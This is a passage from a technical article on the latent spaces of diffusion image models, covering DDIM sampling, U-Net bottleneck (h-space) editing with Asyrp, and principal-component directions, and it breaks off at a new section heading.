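# Interpreting the Latent Spaces of Diffusion Models: Semantic Directions, Disentangled Factors and the Geometry of Denoising

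## How diffusion models make images, and which of their spaces are called latent

Diffusion models are machine-learning systems that generate images by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. Around 2020 they began to replace generative adversarial networks (GANs) as the usual way to make images with a neural network, and image generators such as Stable Diffusion and DALL·E made them familiar to the public. The same method now also produces video and protein structures.

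A latent space is a space of internal representations, where each point is a list of numbers that a model can turn into an output. In a GAN, this space is easy to identify because the network turns one short list of numbers into one picture. Similar lists give similar pictures, and adding a well-chosen vector to a list can change one recognisable property of the picture, such as whether a face smiles, while leaving most of the rest unchanged. Researchers call such a vector a semantic direction.

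Diffusion models have no single list of that kind, but several of their internal quantities could serve the same purpose. Much of the work in this field consists of picking one, looking for semantic directions in it, and checking how moving along them changes the images. Whether such a direction also explains how the model makes images is a separate and harder question.

### Adding noise and estimating it

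To train a diffusion model, one takes a clean image x_0 and mixes it with noise:

x_t = √α_t · x_0 + √(1 − α_t) · n

Here n is an array of independent draws from a standard Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, one for each number in the image, and t is the timestep. The designer chooses the constants α_t in advance, and they fall from nearly 1 at the first timesteps to nearly 0 at the last one, T. When α_t is 0.9, the image has weight 0.95 and the noise has weight 0.32, so the picture is still recognizable. When α_t is 0.01, the weights are 0.10 and 0.995, and the result looks like television static. Jonathan Ho and colleagues introduced the denoising diffusion probabilistic model (DDPM) in 2020. It used 1,000 timesteps and set the pattern for the field. Some papers write this constant with a bar over the α and use the plain letter for the change at a single step.

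Unlike the steps described so far, the denoiser is learned. It is a neural network that takes the noisy image x_t and the timestep t and outputs an estimate ε(x_t, t) of the noise n. Each training step draws an image, a timestep and some noise, mixes the image and noise in proportions set by the timestep, runs the denoiser on the result, and adjusts its weights to shrink the squared difference between ε and n. Many clean images could have led to the same x_t, so the denoiser cannot recover n exactly. The estimate with the smallest average squared error is the mean of the possible values of n, weighted by how probable each one is given x_t.

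An estimate of the noise is also an estimate of the picture. Solving the mixing equation for x_0 gives the predicted clean image:

P_t = (x_t − √(1 − α_t) · ε(x_t, t)) / √α_t

At high noise, P_t averages over many pictures and looks blurry. It sharpens as t falls, which fits the coarse-to-fine order of generation that *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes.

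The same estimate has a second reading. The score is the gradient of the log-density of noisy images: at any noisy image, it points in the direction where the probability density rises fastest. Tweedie's formula, a statistical result that *Generative Models* (2026) applies to DDPMs, connects the score to denoising. For a Gaussian observation, the expected value of the unknown mean equals the observation plus the variance times the score. In the mixing equation the mean is √α_t · x_0 and the variance is 1 − α_t, so for an ideal denoiser

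√α_t · P_t = x_t + (1 − α_t) · score(x_t).

Substituting the definition of P_t gives score(x_t) = −ε(x_t, t) / √(1 − α_t). A network that predicts noise therefore also gives the score, up to a known factor, and removing noise amounts to moving towards more probable images. Lai and colleagues treat denoising and following the score as two of three equivalent accounts of a diffusion model, the third being a flow that carries noise smoothly into data.

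### One sampling step, with and without fresh noise

Generation starts from x_T, which is pure Gaussian noise, and passes through a sequence of less and less noisy images, the denoising trajectory, to reach x_0. Most latent-space research uses a step that comes from Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*:

x_{t−1} = √α_{t−1} · P_t + √(1 − α_{t−1} − σ_t²) · ε(x_t, t) + σ_t · z

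The first term is the predicted image, scaled for the next timestep. The second, the "direction pointing to x_t", adds back less of the noise than the denoiser just estimated. The third adds fresh random noise z, scaled by σ_t, which the user chooses.

For example, if a pixel x_t is 1.0 where α_t = 0.36, and the denoiser estimates its noise at 0.5, the predicted clean value is (1.0 − 0.8 × 0.5) / 0.6 = 1.0. If the next α is 0.64 and no fresh noise is added, the new value is 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1. The image's weight rises from 0.6 to 0.8, and the noise's weight falls from 0.8 to 0.6. Real schedules usually move in much smaller steps. Papers on editing often write the step without fresh noise as x_{t−1} = √α_{t−1} · P_t + D_t, because an editor can change the predicted image P_t and leave the direction term D_t unchanged.

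One trained denoiser works with any choice of σ_t. A particular nonzero choice gives the original DDPM sampler. Setting σ_t to zero removes all randomness after the initial draw and gives a denoising diffusion implicit model, or DDIM. DDIM was originally promoted for its speed. Song and colleagues measured image quality by Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images; lower scores are better. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, DDIM scored 13.36 with ten steps, while DDPM scored 41.07. With the full 1,000 steps, the scores were much closer, at 4.04 for DDIM and 4.73 for DDPM, and a noisier variant of DDPM scored best, at 3.17.

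More importantly for finding a latent space, x_T now determines the image. Under the DDPM sampler, the same x_T leads to widely different images. Under DDIM, Song and colleagues found that images from the same x_T shared most of their high-level features regardless of the number of steps, and that 20 steps often gave nearly the same image as 1,000, apart from details. Blending two starting noises gave sensible images in between. The sampler also runs backwards, from a finished image to a noise that would generate it. This procedure, called inversion, allows these methods to edit real photographs. When Song and colleagues inverted CIFAR-10 test images and regenerated them, the mean squared error (with pixel values between 0 and 1) was 0.014 at ten steps and 0.0001 at 1,000.

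Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020), in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*, worked out the limit of infinitely many tiny steps. In this limit, a random process and a deterministic one both lead from noise back to data, and they need only the score. The random process follows the score at full strength and keeps adding noise, while the deterministic one follows it at half strength and adds none. The two have the same distribution of noisy images at every moment, but they can turn the same starting noise into different images.

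Their analysis implies that a perfect score would completely fix which noise is paired with which image, because the noising process has no trainable parts. An image's code would then depend on the data and the noising process, whichever network had learned the score. *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) tested how closely real models match this prediction. The study gave the same noises to different diffusion models trained on the same data, including a transformer-based one, and counted how often a copy-detection network classified the two outputs as alike. The diffusion models often produced nearly identical images, but the GANs and variational autoencoders (VAEs, another type of generator that decodes a compact code) in the comparison did not. When the training set was small, the diffusion models produced matching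 images because they had all memorised it. When it was large, the matching images were new.

Different diffusion models can turn the same noise into similar images for reasons that have little to do with meaningful features such as smiles or hairstyles. *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models* (Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan, 2026) attributes much of this similarity to the mean and covariance of the pixel values in the training data. The researchers trained convolutional U-Nets and transformers on two sets of 30,000 small face images with no image in common. The same noise gave similar faces across both sets and both architectures, and these faces resembled one another more than they resembled their nearest training images. A linear formula that uses only the mean and covariance reproduced a good part of the resemblance, and the models agreed much less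 when the researchers deliberately split the data so that those statistics differed. The linear account is incomplete, since images closer to its prediction were only slightly more consistent across the two sets (a correlation of 0.244).

### The inside of the denoiser

In most research on latent directions, the denoiser is a U-Net. According to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), engineers first developed this convolutional network for segmenting biomedical images. Its first half, the encoder, shrinks the image grid in stages. Its second half, the decoder, enlarges the grid again so that the noise estimate has the same shape as the noisy input. The smallest grid, in the middle, is the bottleneck. In *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces*, Schaerf (2025) gives the example of an 8 by 8 grid with a vector at each position, where the top-left vector holds mainly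 information about the top left of the picture.

Skip connections carry the encoder's activations directly to decoder layers of matching size, so fine detail can bypass the bottleneck. This suits a network whose output must line up with its input pixel by pixel, but it complicates interpretation because the bottleneck does not hold everything the decoder uses. According to the survey *Conditional Image Synthesis with Diffusion Models* (2024), the DDPM version of the U-Net also has self-attention layers, which let distant parts of the image influence each other. The U-Net takes the timestep as an input, so a single network can handle every noise level.

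Latent diffusion models, such as Stable Diffusion, run the denoiser on a compressed version of the image. A separately trained VAE compresses the image beforehand and converts the result back into pixels afterwards. These models also use cross-attention layers, through which a text prompt can influence the image.

Many newer systems, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux, replace the U-Net with a transformer, the architecture behind large language models, which treats the image as a sequence of patches. The standard design keeps the sequence the same length in every layer, so it has no bottleneck, and methods that depend on one do not carry over directly.

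### Five candidates for the latent space

Schaerf argues that people who speak of a latent space usually assume it has four properties. Every point should decode to a sensible image (density). Small moves should make small changes (smoothness). Distances should match perceived similarity, with mixtures lying in between (organisation). The point should also account for most of what appears in the image (relevance). In her account, the codes of GANs and VAEs have all four properties, but none of the candidate spaces in diffusion models does. Her ratings are based on a few example images for each space, so they are more useful as a checklist than as measurements.

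The **initial noise x_T** determines the whole image when the sampler is deterministic and there is no prompt. It has as many numbers as the image (or its compressed version), so it is not a summary of the image. In a text-to-image model, the prompt also shapes the image, and the noise mainly determines layout. Schaerf finds that the noise affects only composition, and that changing it modestly soon produces an unrelated picture. *Consistent Image Layout Editing with Diffusion Models* (2025) also reports that the initial noise contains layout information, and that edits occasionally fail with one noise and work with another. Several studies find that some noises suit a given prompt better than others, and *Golden RPG* (2026) builds on this finding. Schaerf concludes that noise space has no organisation at all, which is hard to reconcile with the smooth blends in the DDIM experiments. The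 results probably differ because each DDIM model learned a single collection, such as celebrity faces, and had no prompt that also influenced the image.

**Intermediate noisy images x_t.** If the sampler is deterministic and the prompt stays the same, any x_t determines the whole trajectory. If the sampler adds fresh noise, x_t leaves much of the picture undetermined early in sampling and very little near the end. x_t is difficult to use as a code because it is nearly pure noise when t is near T and nearly the finished picture when t is near 0, so there is no reason to expect one vector to have the same effect at every step.

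The **text embedding** comes from a separate language encoder, such as CLIP or T5, which turns each word or piece of a word into a vector. Cross-attention feeds these vectors to the denoiser. They strongly influence what the picture shows, but they do not decide where things go or, if the prompt asks for a dog, which particular dog appears. The same prompt gives a different picture for each initial noise. A point between two embeddings may not produce a mixture of their pictures. When Schaerf interpolated between the embeddings for a dog and for an astronomer riding a horse, she got the interior of a room.

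The **compressed image** space gives latent diffusion its name, which causes a good deal of confusion. It might be a grid of 64 by 64 positions with four numbers at each, or 16,384 numbers in total. The final point in this space determines the picture almost completely, since only the VAE's decoder is left to run. But that point is already a small picture, and Schaerf likens decoding it to decompressing a JPEG file. The noisy images x_t of a latent diffusion model are also points in this space, so the term "noise space" covers both pixel models and compressed ones.

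Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022), in *Diffusion Models already have a Semantic Latent Space*, gave the **bottleneck activations h_t** the name h-space and reported that it suits semantic editing. h-space includes the activations at every timestep, as *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023) makes explicit, so a 50-step run has fifty of them for a single image. Jeong, Kwon and Uh (2024), in *Training-free Content Injection using h-space in Diffusion Models*, tested whether h determines the content of an image as a GAN's code does. They inverted two photographs to noise, then regenerated the first while replacing its bottleneck activations at each step with those of the second. The resulting image showed the person from the second photograph with the colours and background of the first, but it was badly distorted. They attribute the distortion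 to the skip connections, because the magnitudes of h and its own skip activations are normally correlated and the swap breaks that correlation.

Schaerf and her colleagues ran a broader version of the same experiment, transplanting the activations of one layer at a time from one image's generation into another's. In every model they tested, some layers controlled the structure of the image, others its content, and others its colour and surface detail. The layers responsible for each varied greatly between models. The most critical layers are in the bottleneck and early decoder in Stable Diffusion XL, but late in the encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2. The transformer models have similarly specialised layers but no bottleneck. If these results are right, the bottleneck is not special in general, and a result about h-space in one model needs to be checked again in others.

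Directions are easier to test in a GAN than in a diffusion model. A GAN receives a single code once, and that code determines nearly everything in the image, so an investigator can simply add a direction to it and look at the result. With a diffusion model, the investigator must also choose a space, a range of timesteps and a term of the sampling equation, and account for information that reaches the image by other routes. But directions are harder to carry over between training runs in GANs. Wang and colleagues point out that nothing fixes the orientation of a GAN's Gaussian code space, which can rotate arbitrarily from one run to the next. A direction from one run therefore means nothing in another, whereas the noise spaces of separately trained diffusion models tend to align. Neither kind of model is guaranteed to learn a disentangled representation, in which each part corresponds to one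 underlying factor of variation in the data.

### Measuring steps and distances

Several methods for finding directions start by identifying the small moves in a latent space that change the output most. These can be found from the Jacobian of the map from that space to the output, which is the matrix of derivatives that turns a small change of input into the resulting change of output. For example, if the Jacobian at some point has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), a step of length 0.1 in the direction (1, 1) changes the output by 0.3, while a step of the same length in the direction (1, −1) changes it by only 0.1.

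Those two directions are the singular vectors of this Jacobian, and the stretching factors 3 and 1 are its singular values. In general, the input (or right) singular vectors of a matrix are perpendicular directions that stay perpendicular in the output, and the matrix stretches the first of them most. In this example neither lies along a coordinate axis. This is typical, so changing one number of a latent vector at a time is rarely the best way to see how the output depends on that vector.

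A direction that changes the image a lot need not match anything a person would name. In the linear sampler of Wang and colleagues, the singular vectors of the map from noise to image are the principal components of the training data, the perpendicular directions along which the images vary most. When the starting noise is strong, the map stretches a component about ten times as much as one with a hundredth of its variance. The sampler's top directions are therefore the pixel patterns that vary most across the dataset.

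A Riemannian metric is a rule for measuring the length of a small step in a space, and it may vary from point to point. The Jacobian gives one such metric, the pullback metric, which measures a small latent step by the length of the change it causes in the output. Under this metric, the two steps of 0.1 have lengths 0.3 and 0.1. A geodesic is a locally shortest path under a given metric. On a globe, it is an arc of a great circle, which looks bent on a flat map. In a latent space, a straight line between two points may cross a region where the picture changes abruptly and then changes back. A geodesic under the pullback metric can bend around that region to keep the total change small.

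## The bottleneck of the U-Net as a semantic space

Before 2022, people could edit a photograph with a diffusion model by guiding generation with a second image, but it was hard to control which of that image's attributes carried over. They could also use a classifier's gradient to adjust the image at each denoising step, but they first had to train the classifier on noisy images. A third option was to fine-tune the whole model separately for each attribute. With a GAN, adding one vector to the latent code is enough to edit an image. Kwon and colleagues looked for a place in an unmodified, pretrained diffusion model where adding a vector would edit images the same way, and chose the bottleneck of the U-Net.

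They had ruled out two places that seemed more obvious to edit. Adjusting the starting noise x_T to match a text description tends to distort the image or change the wrong thing. Adding a shift to the denoiser's noise estimate at every step seems to do almost nothing, and the sampling equation shows why.

### Why a shift in the noise estimate nearly cancels

The noise estimate ε enters a DDIM step twice, with a minus sign inside the predicted image P_t and with a plus sign in the direction term D_t. If ε + d replaces ε in both places, x_{t−1} changes by

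[√(1 − α_{t−1}) − √α_{t−1} · √(1 − α_t) / √α_t] · d

Suppose α_t = 0.50 and α_{t−1} = 0.51. Adding a shift d to the predicted noise changes x_{t−1} by −0.714d through the predicted image and by +0.700d through the direction term, for a net change of about −0.014d. Kwon and colleagues state a theorem that this change is negligible when the noise schedule moves in small steps. When they added random noise to both terms, the final image looked the same as the original.

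Their solution, the asymmetric reverse process (Asyrp), uses the shifted estimate in the predicted image and the original estimate in the direction term:

x_{t−1} = √α_{t−1} · P_t(shifted) + D_t(original)

Now the full −0.714d survives, about fifty times as much as before.

However, the theorem covers only a single step, and small changes can add up over many steps. Collecting the terms of an ordinary DDIM step shows that the entire noise estimate enters x_{t−1} with that same coefficient of −0.014. A sampler with 1,000 steps builds an image from many corrections of this size. Shifts in a consistent direction can accumulate in the same way, while random shifts tend to average out, which may be why the random-noise test showed no effect.

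Experiments support this reading. In *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, Haas and colleagues added their bottleneck shifts to both terms and still changed the age, pose and expression of faces. Asyrp made the edits stronger, but the symmetric version gave very similar pictures once they adjusted the scale of the shift, and it needs only one U-Net pass per step instead of Asyrp's two. Most of their results use the DDPM sampler, whose fresh noise shrinks the direction term and so weakens the cancellation. In the example above, −0.028d would remain instead of −0.014d. Taking fewer, larger steps also weakens the cancellation. A jump from α = 0.50 to 0.60 without fresh noise leaves −0.142d. The asymmetry therefore strengthens semantic edits in h-space but is not necessary for them.

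### Finding a shift from a text description

Kwon and colleagues first used Asyrp to shift the noise estimate directly. A shift optimised to make one face smile had a fairly small effect on that face and distorted other faces. They then shifted the bottleneck activations h_t instead, by adding a vector Δh_t. The decoder turns the result into a new noise estimate, and Asyrp uses this estimate only to compute the predicted image.

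To find Δh_t, they use CLIP, a model that places images and text in a shared embedding space. To get a text direction for a smile, they subtract the embedding of "face" from that of "smiling face". They get an image direction by subtracting the embedding of the original predicted image from that of the edited one. The training loss is one minus the cosine of the angle between these directions, plus a penalty on the pixel difference between the edited and original predictions. Training adjusts the shift and keeps the diffusion model's weights fixed.

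Optimising a separate shift for every timestep is slow and needs careful tuning. Kwon and colleagues therefore trained a small network with two convolutional layers that takes the image's activations h_t and the timestep t and outputs the shift. Training for each attribute takes 1,000 images and about 20 minutes on three graphics cards. Nearly all of their published edits come from such networks. This makes the edits harder to compare with GAN directions, which are fixed vectors, because the network can adapt the shift to each face.

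They chose the bottleneck partly because it has the smallest grid and no skip connection feeds into it directly. They then trained shifts at the other layers for comparison. Shifts at the first six layers produced hardly any visible change, and shifts at layers after the ninth produced severe artefacts. The layers next to the bottleneck, which is layer 8, also gave the desired edits but were harder to tune, so the bottleneck was the best of several workable layers in these models.

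### Choosing when to edit

The sampler determines the broad content of an image early, so Asyrp edits only the early part of the denoising trajectory. Kwon and colleagues compare the predicted image P_t with the original photograph using LPIPS, a measure of perceptual difference based on the features of a neural network. They stop editing when the distance falls to 0.33, because the prediction then already shows nearly all of the visible attributes. Larger changes need more editing steps, so they lower this threshold in proportion to the distance between the CLIP embeddings of the source and target descriptions.

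For faces, this rule applies a smile edit from timestep 1,000 down to 513. The edit that turns a face into a Pixar character continues to 446, and the one that turns it into a Frida Kahlo self-portrait continues to 321. The sampler then runs normally until timestep 167, after which it adds fresh noise at each step to sharpen the details. The value 0.33 was chosen empirically. Stopping much earlier made the edits too weak, and stopping much later degraded the image.

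### Testing the four claimed properties

Kwon and colleagues claim that h-space has four properties: homogeneity, linearity, robustness and consistency across timesteps. They applied Asyrp to pretrained models of celebrity faces (CelebA-HQ), churches and bedrooms (LSUN), dogs (AFHQ) and painted portraits (MetFaces), using three U-Net designs, DDPM++, iDDPM and ADM. They also asked 80 people to compare Asyrp's edits with those of DiffusionCLIP, which fine-tunes the whole model. Participants preferred Asyrp overall in 95% of comparisons for smiling and sad faces, 77% for churches, and 63% for changes that took faces outside the training data, such as turning them into Neanderthals. The survey is good evidence that Asyrp's edits look better, but it did not test the four properties, for which the evidence is mostly example pictures, largely of faces.

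Homogeneity means that the same shift has the same effect on different images. A shift optimised to make one face smile also made other faces smile, and the average of the shifts for 20 faces worked almost as well as each face's own shift. Directions were harder to learn on ImageNet, whose photographs are much more varied. A single orange, several oranges and a cut orange had different latents, so the researchers had to gather similar images first. Similarly, the unsupervised methods of Haas and colleagues found less interpretable directions for churches and bedrooms than for faces. Homogeneity may depend on the images being alike, as photographs of aligned faces unusually are.

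Linearity means that scaling a shift scales its effect. Doubling the smile shift broadens the smile, and reversing the shift removes it, even though training never included the negative direction. Adding the shifts for "young", "sad" and "Neanderthal" also combines their effects. *asyrp extension*, an independent reproduction, confirmed the gradual change for smiles at strengths from −1 to 1, although it did not match the original CLIP scores.

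Strengthening a smile edit can also increase changes to other attributes. He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *CASL*, scaled Asyrp's smile shift from −2 to 2 and found that it also altered identity, hairstyle and apparent sex. They measured how well identity was preserved with ArcFace, a face-recognition network that gives a perfect match a score of 1. Inverting and regenerating a photograph without an edit scored 0.94, and adding a smile with Asyrp scored 0.24. They also used classifiers to measure the change in the target attribute and divided it by the average change in unrelated attributes. Asyrp's ratio was 3.2 for smiles but 0.94 for large noses, so the nose edit changed the average unrelated attribute slightly more than it changed the nose. The test used only 32 images per attribute, and the scores varied widely. He and colleagues were also comparing Asyrp with their own method, which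 injects its shift only once during sampling and so is less likely to disturb the rest of the face. Even so, the drop in identity from 0.94 to 0.24 strongly suggests that Asyrp's direction changes more than the smile.

Robustness means that changes in h-space do not ruin the image. Kwon and colleagues added random vectors of the same length as the smile shift and got realistic faces with small changes. Vectors three times as long gave more varied but still realistic faces, while random changes to the noise estimate caused severe distortions. Part of this contrast is unsurprising, because noise added to the noise estimate goes directly into the predicted image, pixel by pixel, while noise added at the bottleneck first passes through a trained decoder.

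Haas and colleagues also found that small random shifts did little, but in their experiment larger ones rapidly degraded the image. The two experiments set their scales differently, so the results may not conflict, but there is clearly a limit to how far one can move an image in h-space without damaging it. The small random shifts also make semantic directions more notable, because they show that most shifts of the same size do not produce a smile or a change of age.

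The last property, consistency, means that the same shift works at every timestep. Kwon and colleagues averaged the smile shift over images and timesteps, and the single vector still gave similar edits, with occasional differences in details such as hair. The match was worse for targets outside the training data. The shifts for individual timesteps also moved further from the average as sampling went on, so consistency is only approximate and is weakest near the end.

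### What the bottleneck leaves out

In the CelebA model that Haas and colleagues used, h_t has 512 channels on an 8 by 8 grid, or 32,768 numbers per timestep. That is a sixth of the 196,608 numbers in the image, but a 50-step run produces about 1.6 million bottleneck activations, about eight times the size of the image.

Even this large set of activations does not fully determine the picture. Haas and colleagues generated two faces, then generated both again with their bottleneck activations swapped at every timestep, keeping the starting noise and all later random draws the same. High-level features such as the person's sex switched between the pictures, but each picture kept its own background. In another experiment, they subtracted the activations for a picture of a non-smiling person from those for a smiling one. Adding a fifth of the difference to the activations for a picture of a third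 person made that person smile.

The background reaches the image through the skip connections and through the sampling equation, which carries x_t forward directly. Both routes bypass the bottleneck. In the earlier example, x_{t−1} equals 1.01 times x_t, minus 0.014 times the noise estimate, so the next noisy image is mostly the current one.

Architecture experiments also suggest that skip connections supply information that a bottleneck loses. *Exploring the Design Factors of Pixel-space Diffusion* (2026) added long skip connections to two transformer-based denoisers. They improved Fréchet Inception Distance from 3.50 to 3.10 in the denoiser that compresses its intermediate activations, but made almost no difference in the one that keeps a constant width (3.59 without and 3.63 with). According to *U-REPA* (2025), the shrinking grid of a U-Net likewise produces compact, semantically rich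 features, and the skip connections make up for lost information.

h_t is therefore better suited to controlling an image than to encoding one. In DDIM sampling, x_T already determines the unedited image, so an edited one requires only x_T and the shifts. h_t also cannot be decoded by itself, because the decoder requires the matching skip activations as well. *Diffusion Mental Averages* (2026), which tries to produce an average image of a concept, describes the similar obstacle that a diffusion model's semantic space changes over time and has no direct decoder. Its method therefore optimises several starting noises until their denoising trajectories converge.

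The bottleneck's influence also depends on the model. In *Training-Free Style and Content Transfer by Leveraging U-Net Skip Connections*, Schaerf, Alfarano and colleagues (2025) repeated the swap in Stable Diffusion and found that exchanging h-space had almost no visible effect. Exchanging a group of skip connections from the encoder's third block had a much larger one. When they moved these activations from a picture of an elephant to one of a zebra, the result had the elephant's outline and the zebra's stripes. Most of the early h-space results came from models trained on a single kind of image without text prompts, which may explain the difference.

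### How later work uses h-space

Researchers have since developed better ways to move within the bottleneck. Jeong and colleagues, whose direct swap had distorted faces, got better results by gradually blending the two images' activations while preserving their magnitude. In *GeoNaviDiff*, Sun, Guo and colleagues (2026) extend this concern with magnitude to Asyrp, where adding a vector usually changes the length of h_t and disturbs its relation to the skip activations. Even a shift perpendicular to h_t lengthens it, by about 12% if the shift is half as long as h_t.

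Sun and colleagues instead rotate h_t, which keeps its length fixed, and take the direction of rotation from a GAN. The GAN reconstructs a photograph and makes a second version with one property changed. They add the same noise to both versions, measure the rotation between their bottleneck activations, and apply it to the activations of the real photograph. A network learns to predict this rotation from the GAN edit, the timestep and the photograph's activations, so one network can handle many properties. The method keeps Asyrp's three phases of editing, normal denoising and added noise. They report cleaner edits and better image fidelity than the methods they compared it with.

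Other recent work uses h-space for practical tasks. *FLUID* (2025) hides people's identities in photographs by shifting bottleneck activations with Asyrp's equation. It uses a diffusion model because GANs often fail to reconstruct a real face accurately enough to edit it. Studying and reducing bias is another common application. In *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), all but one of the baseline debiasing methods act on the bottleneck. *SCALEX* (2025) obtains h-space directions from text prompts without training and uses them to explore biases across hundreds of prompts. It describes the directions as stable across random seeds and timesteps.

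*Fully Unsupervised Self-debiasing of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) found that raw h-space activations did not group well by meaning. Its method therefore first learns a projection into a space where they do, then edits h-space so that the resulting groups appear equally often. This finding is compatible with the success of individual directions, because a space can contain a usable direction for age or sex even if the distances between its points mostly reflect other things.

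In *Through Van Gogh's Eyes*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) used the bottleneck to change artistic style, which Asyrp seldom did. They trained a small network on hundreds of works by one artist, always with the prompt "A painting", to produce a shift that helps the model denoise those works. They also plotted the bottleneck activations of 500 works each by Van Gogh and Monet, which formed separate clusters at every noise level they showed. The clusters show that h-space contains information about style, but not how much the denoiser relies on it. Their edits are more direct evidence that the bottleneck can influence style in a latent diffusion model. This need not contradict the weak effect of swapping activations in Stable Diffusion, because a trained shift can move activations in directions, or to magnitudes, that a swap between two ordinary images would not.

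## Directions shared by all images: principal components, learned shifts and labelled examples

Asyrp starts from a text description, so it finds only attributes that someone thought to describe. Haas and colleagues looked for directions without a description by applying principal component analysis (PCA) to the bottleneck activations. They also computed directions from labelled images. Each direction consists of one fixed vector per timestep, which an editor can add to the activations of any image without training a network to adapt it.

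### Principal components of the bottleneck

The idea comes from GANs. *GANSpace* (Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2020) applied PCA to random latent codes or to early activations. It found that moving along many of the leading components, those capturing the most variance, changed something recognisable in the image, such as viewpoint or age.

To do the same in h-space, Haas and colleagues generate a collection of images with a model of celebrity faces and store h_t at every timestep. At each timestep they flatten the activations of each image into a list of 32,768 numbers and compute the principal components across images. Ten thousand images over 50 steps would fill about 65 gigabytes, so they use incremental PCA, which takes the data in batches and updates its estimate after each one. The j-th editing direction joins the j-th component from every timestep, and an edit adds it with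 a chosen strength γ:

h_t(edited) = h_t + γ · v_{j,t} at every timestep t

The leading components included directions for pose, sex, age and smiling. Nearly all of them changed the whole face, and only the smiling direction affected a single region. No component closed the eyes, which is expected from a method that ranks directions by their variance over many images, because closed eyes are rare in portraits and cover few pixels. The paper shows only a selection of edits and does not report how many components had a clear meaning.

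Haas and colleagues link their weaker results for churches and bedrooms to the poorer alignment of those images. In aligned portraits, each cell of the 8 by 8 grid nearly always covers the same part of the face, so PCA compares mouths with mouths. In bedrooms, the same cell may cover a pillow in one picture and a window in the next.

The small random shifts that had so little effect in their experiments were a control for these components and had the same length, but matching only the length is a weak control. In 32,768 dimensions, a random vector typically has a cosine of about 0.006 with any given component, so it points almost entirely along directions in which the activations hardly vary. If the first component held 5% of the total variance, the activations would spread about 40 times as widely along it as along a typical random direction. The comparison therefore suggests that the decoder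 responds to the directions in which its input normally varies, but it doesn't show whether the individual components are better than other directions in the same high-variance region.

Härkönen and colleagues made a more informative comparison in a GAN trained on cat images. When they fixed the first eight of 512 principal coordinates and randomised the rest, the cat's appearance changed but its pose stayed roughly constant. Doing the reverse changed the pose and preserved the appearance. Using eight random directions instead did not separate pose from appearance. This test cannot distinguish the effects of individual components from those of mixtures of them. *SteerCheck* (2026), a method for auditing directions added to a network's activations, includes a control that can, by drawing random directions from the space spanned by the top eight components. Haas and colleagues did not run this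 test. If such mixtures gave equally recognisable edits in h-space, PCA would have found a useful subspace, but its axes would be no more meaningful than other directions within it.

### What PCA guarantees

Suppose that h_t had only two numbers, the first controlling glasses and the second apparent age. Let each have a variance of 5 and let their covariance be 4, a correlation of 0.8, because older people in the training photographs wear glasses more often. The first principal component is then (1, 1), with a variance of 9, and the second is (1, −1), with a variance of 1. Moving along the first adds glasses and makes the person older, while moving along the second adds glasses and makes the person younger. Neither component corresponds to glasses or age alone, even though the components are perpendicular and the coordinates along them are uncorrelated.

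If the correlation is removed and the two variances stay equal, every direction in the plane has a variance of 5, so any perpendicular pair of directions is a valid set of principal components. In a finite sample, the variances will differ slightly by chance, and PCA will return the pair that best fits that sample. A second set of images could give a quite different pair.

Uncorrelated coordinates can also depend on each other. If the points lie evenly around a ring, the horizontal and vertical coordinates have zero correlation, but a point at the far right must have a height of zero. PCA uses only means and covariances, so it cannot detect this kind of dependence.

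PCA also doesn't take the decoder into account, so a component could have a large variance and hardly affect the picture, or combine a change of expression with a change in the lighting. Experiments have linked high variance in h-space to recognisable edits in models of faces, but the mathematics doesn't imply that the link holds for other models.

In practice, some components mix attributes. In the face GAN that Härkönen and colleagues studied, the first component mostly changed apparent sex, while the second changed both apparent sex and head rotation. Applying the second component to only the first three layers gave a purer rotation. In *Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization*, Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan (2023) instead replaced PCA with independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for statistically independent components and does not require them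 to be perpendicular in the original space. With 100 components in StyleGAN2, a widely used image GAN, they judged the edits to be better separated and found directions for body weight, brightness and background that PCA had missed.

Their numerical evidence is less helpful. Edited images had a Fréchet Inception Distance of 20.13 from unedited ones with ICA and 25.26 with PCA, but a direction that changed almost nothing would also give a low distance. In a smaller GAN, ICA did not improve this measure and made edits only slightly cleaner as they added components. Palaev and colleagues conclude that ICA works only where the space already contains independent components. Like ICA, sparse autoencoders don't require directions to be perpendicular. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, makes the same objection to PCA on neural activations in general,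 since the features of interest often correlate or overlap. It reports that PCA did worse than most other methods in recent benchmarks of steering and concept detection.

### Matching components across timesteps

Running PCA separately at each timestep can produce components whose signs and order differ between timesteps, a problem that a GAN does not have. If v is a principal component, −v is equally valid, so the third component might point towards a smile at half of the timesteps and away from it at the other half. Joining them would give an edit that largely cancels itself out. If pose and age have nearly equal variances, pose might be second at one timestep and third at the next, so the second joined direction would mix pose and age.

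Haas and colleagues do not describe a step for matching the signs or order of components across timesteps, but their clean edits suggest that both were mostly consistent for the components they show. Neighbouring timesteps receive very similar noisy images, so their activations and leading components should be similar too. PCA software also commonly fixes the sign by a convention, such as making the largest entry positive, so the signs match as long as the same entry remains the largest. Lower components are more likely to swap places because their variances are closer together.

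A simple safeguard is to compare each component with those at the previous timestep, pair the ones with the largest absolute cosine, and flip the sign wherever the cosine is negative. Another is to join the activations from all timesteps before running PCA, which gives each component a single sign and rank but makes the vectors much longer. Researchers who have labels can use them to set the sign instead. *EasySteer* (2025), a framework for steering language models, projects positive and negative examples onto the component and reverses it if the negative ones score higher on average.

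### Learning shifts that a second network can recognise

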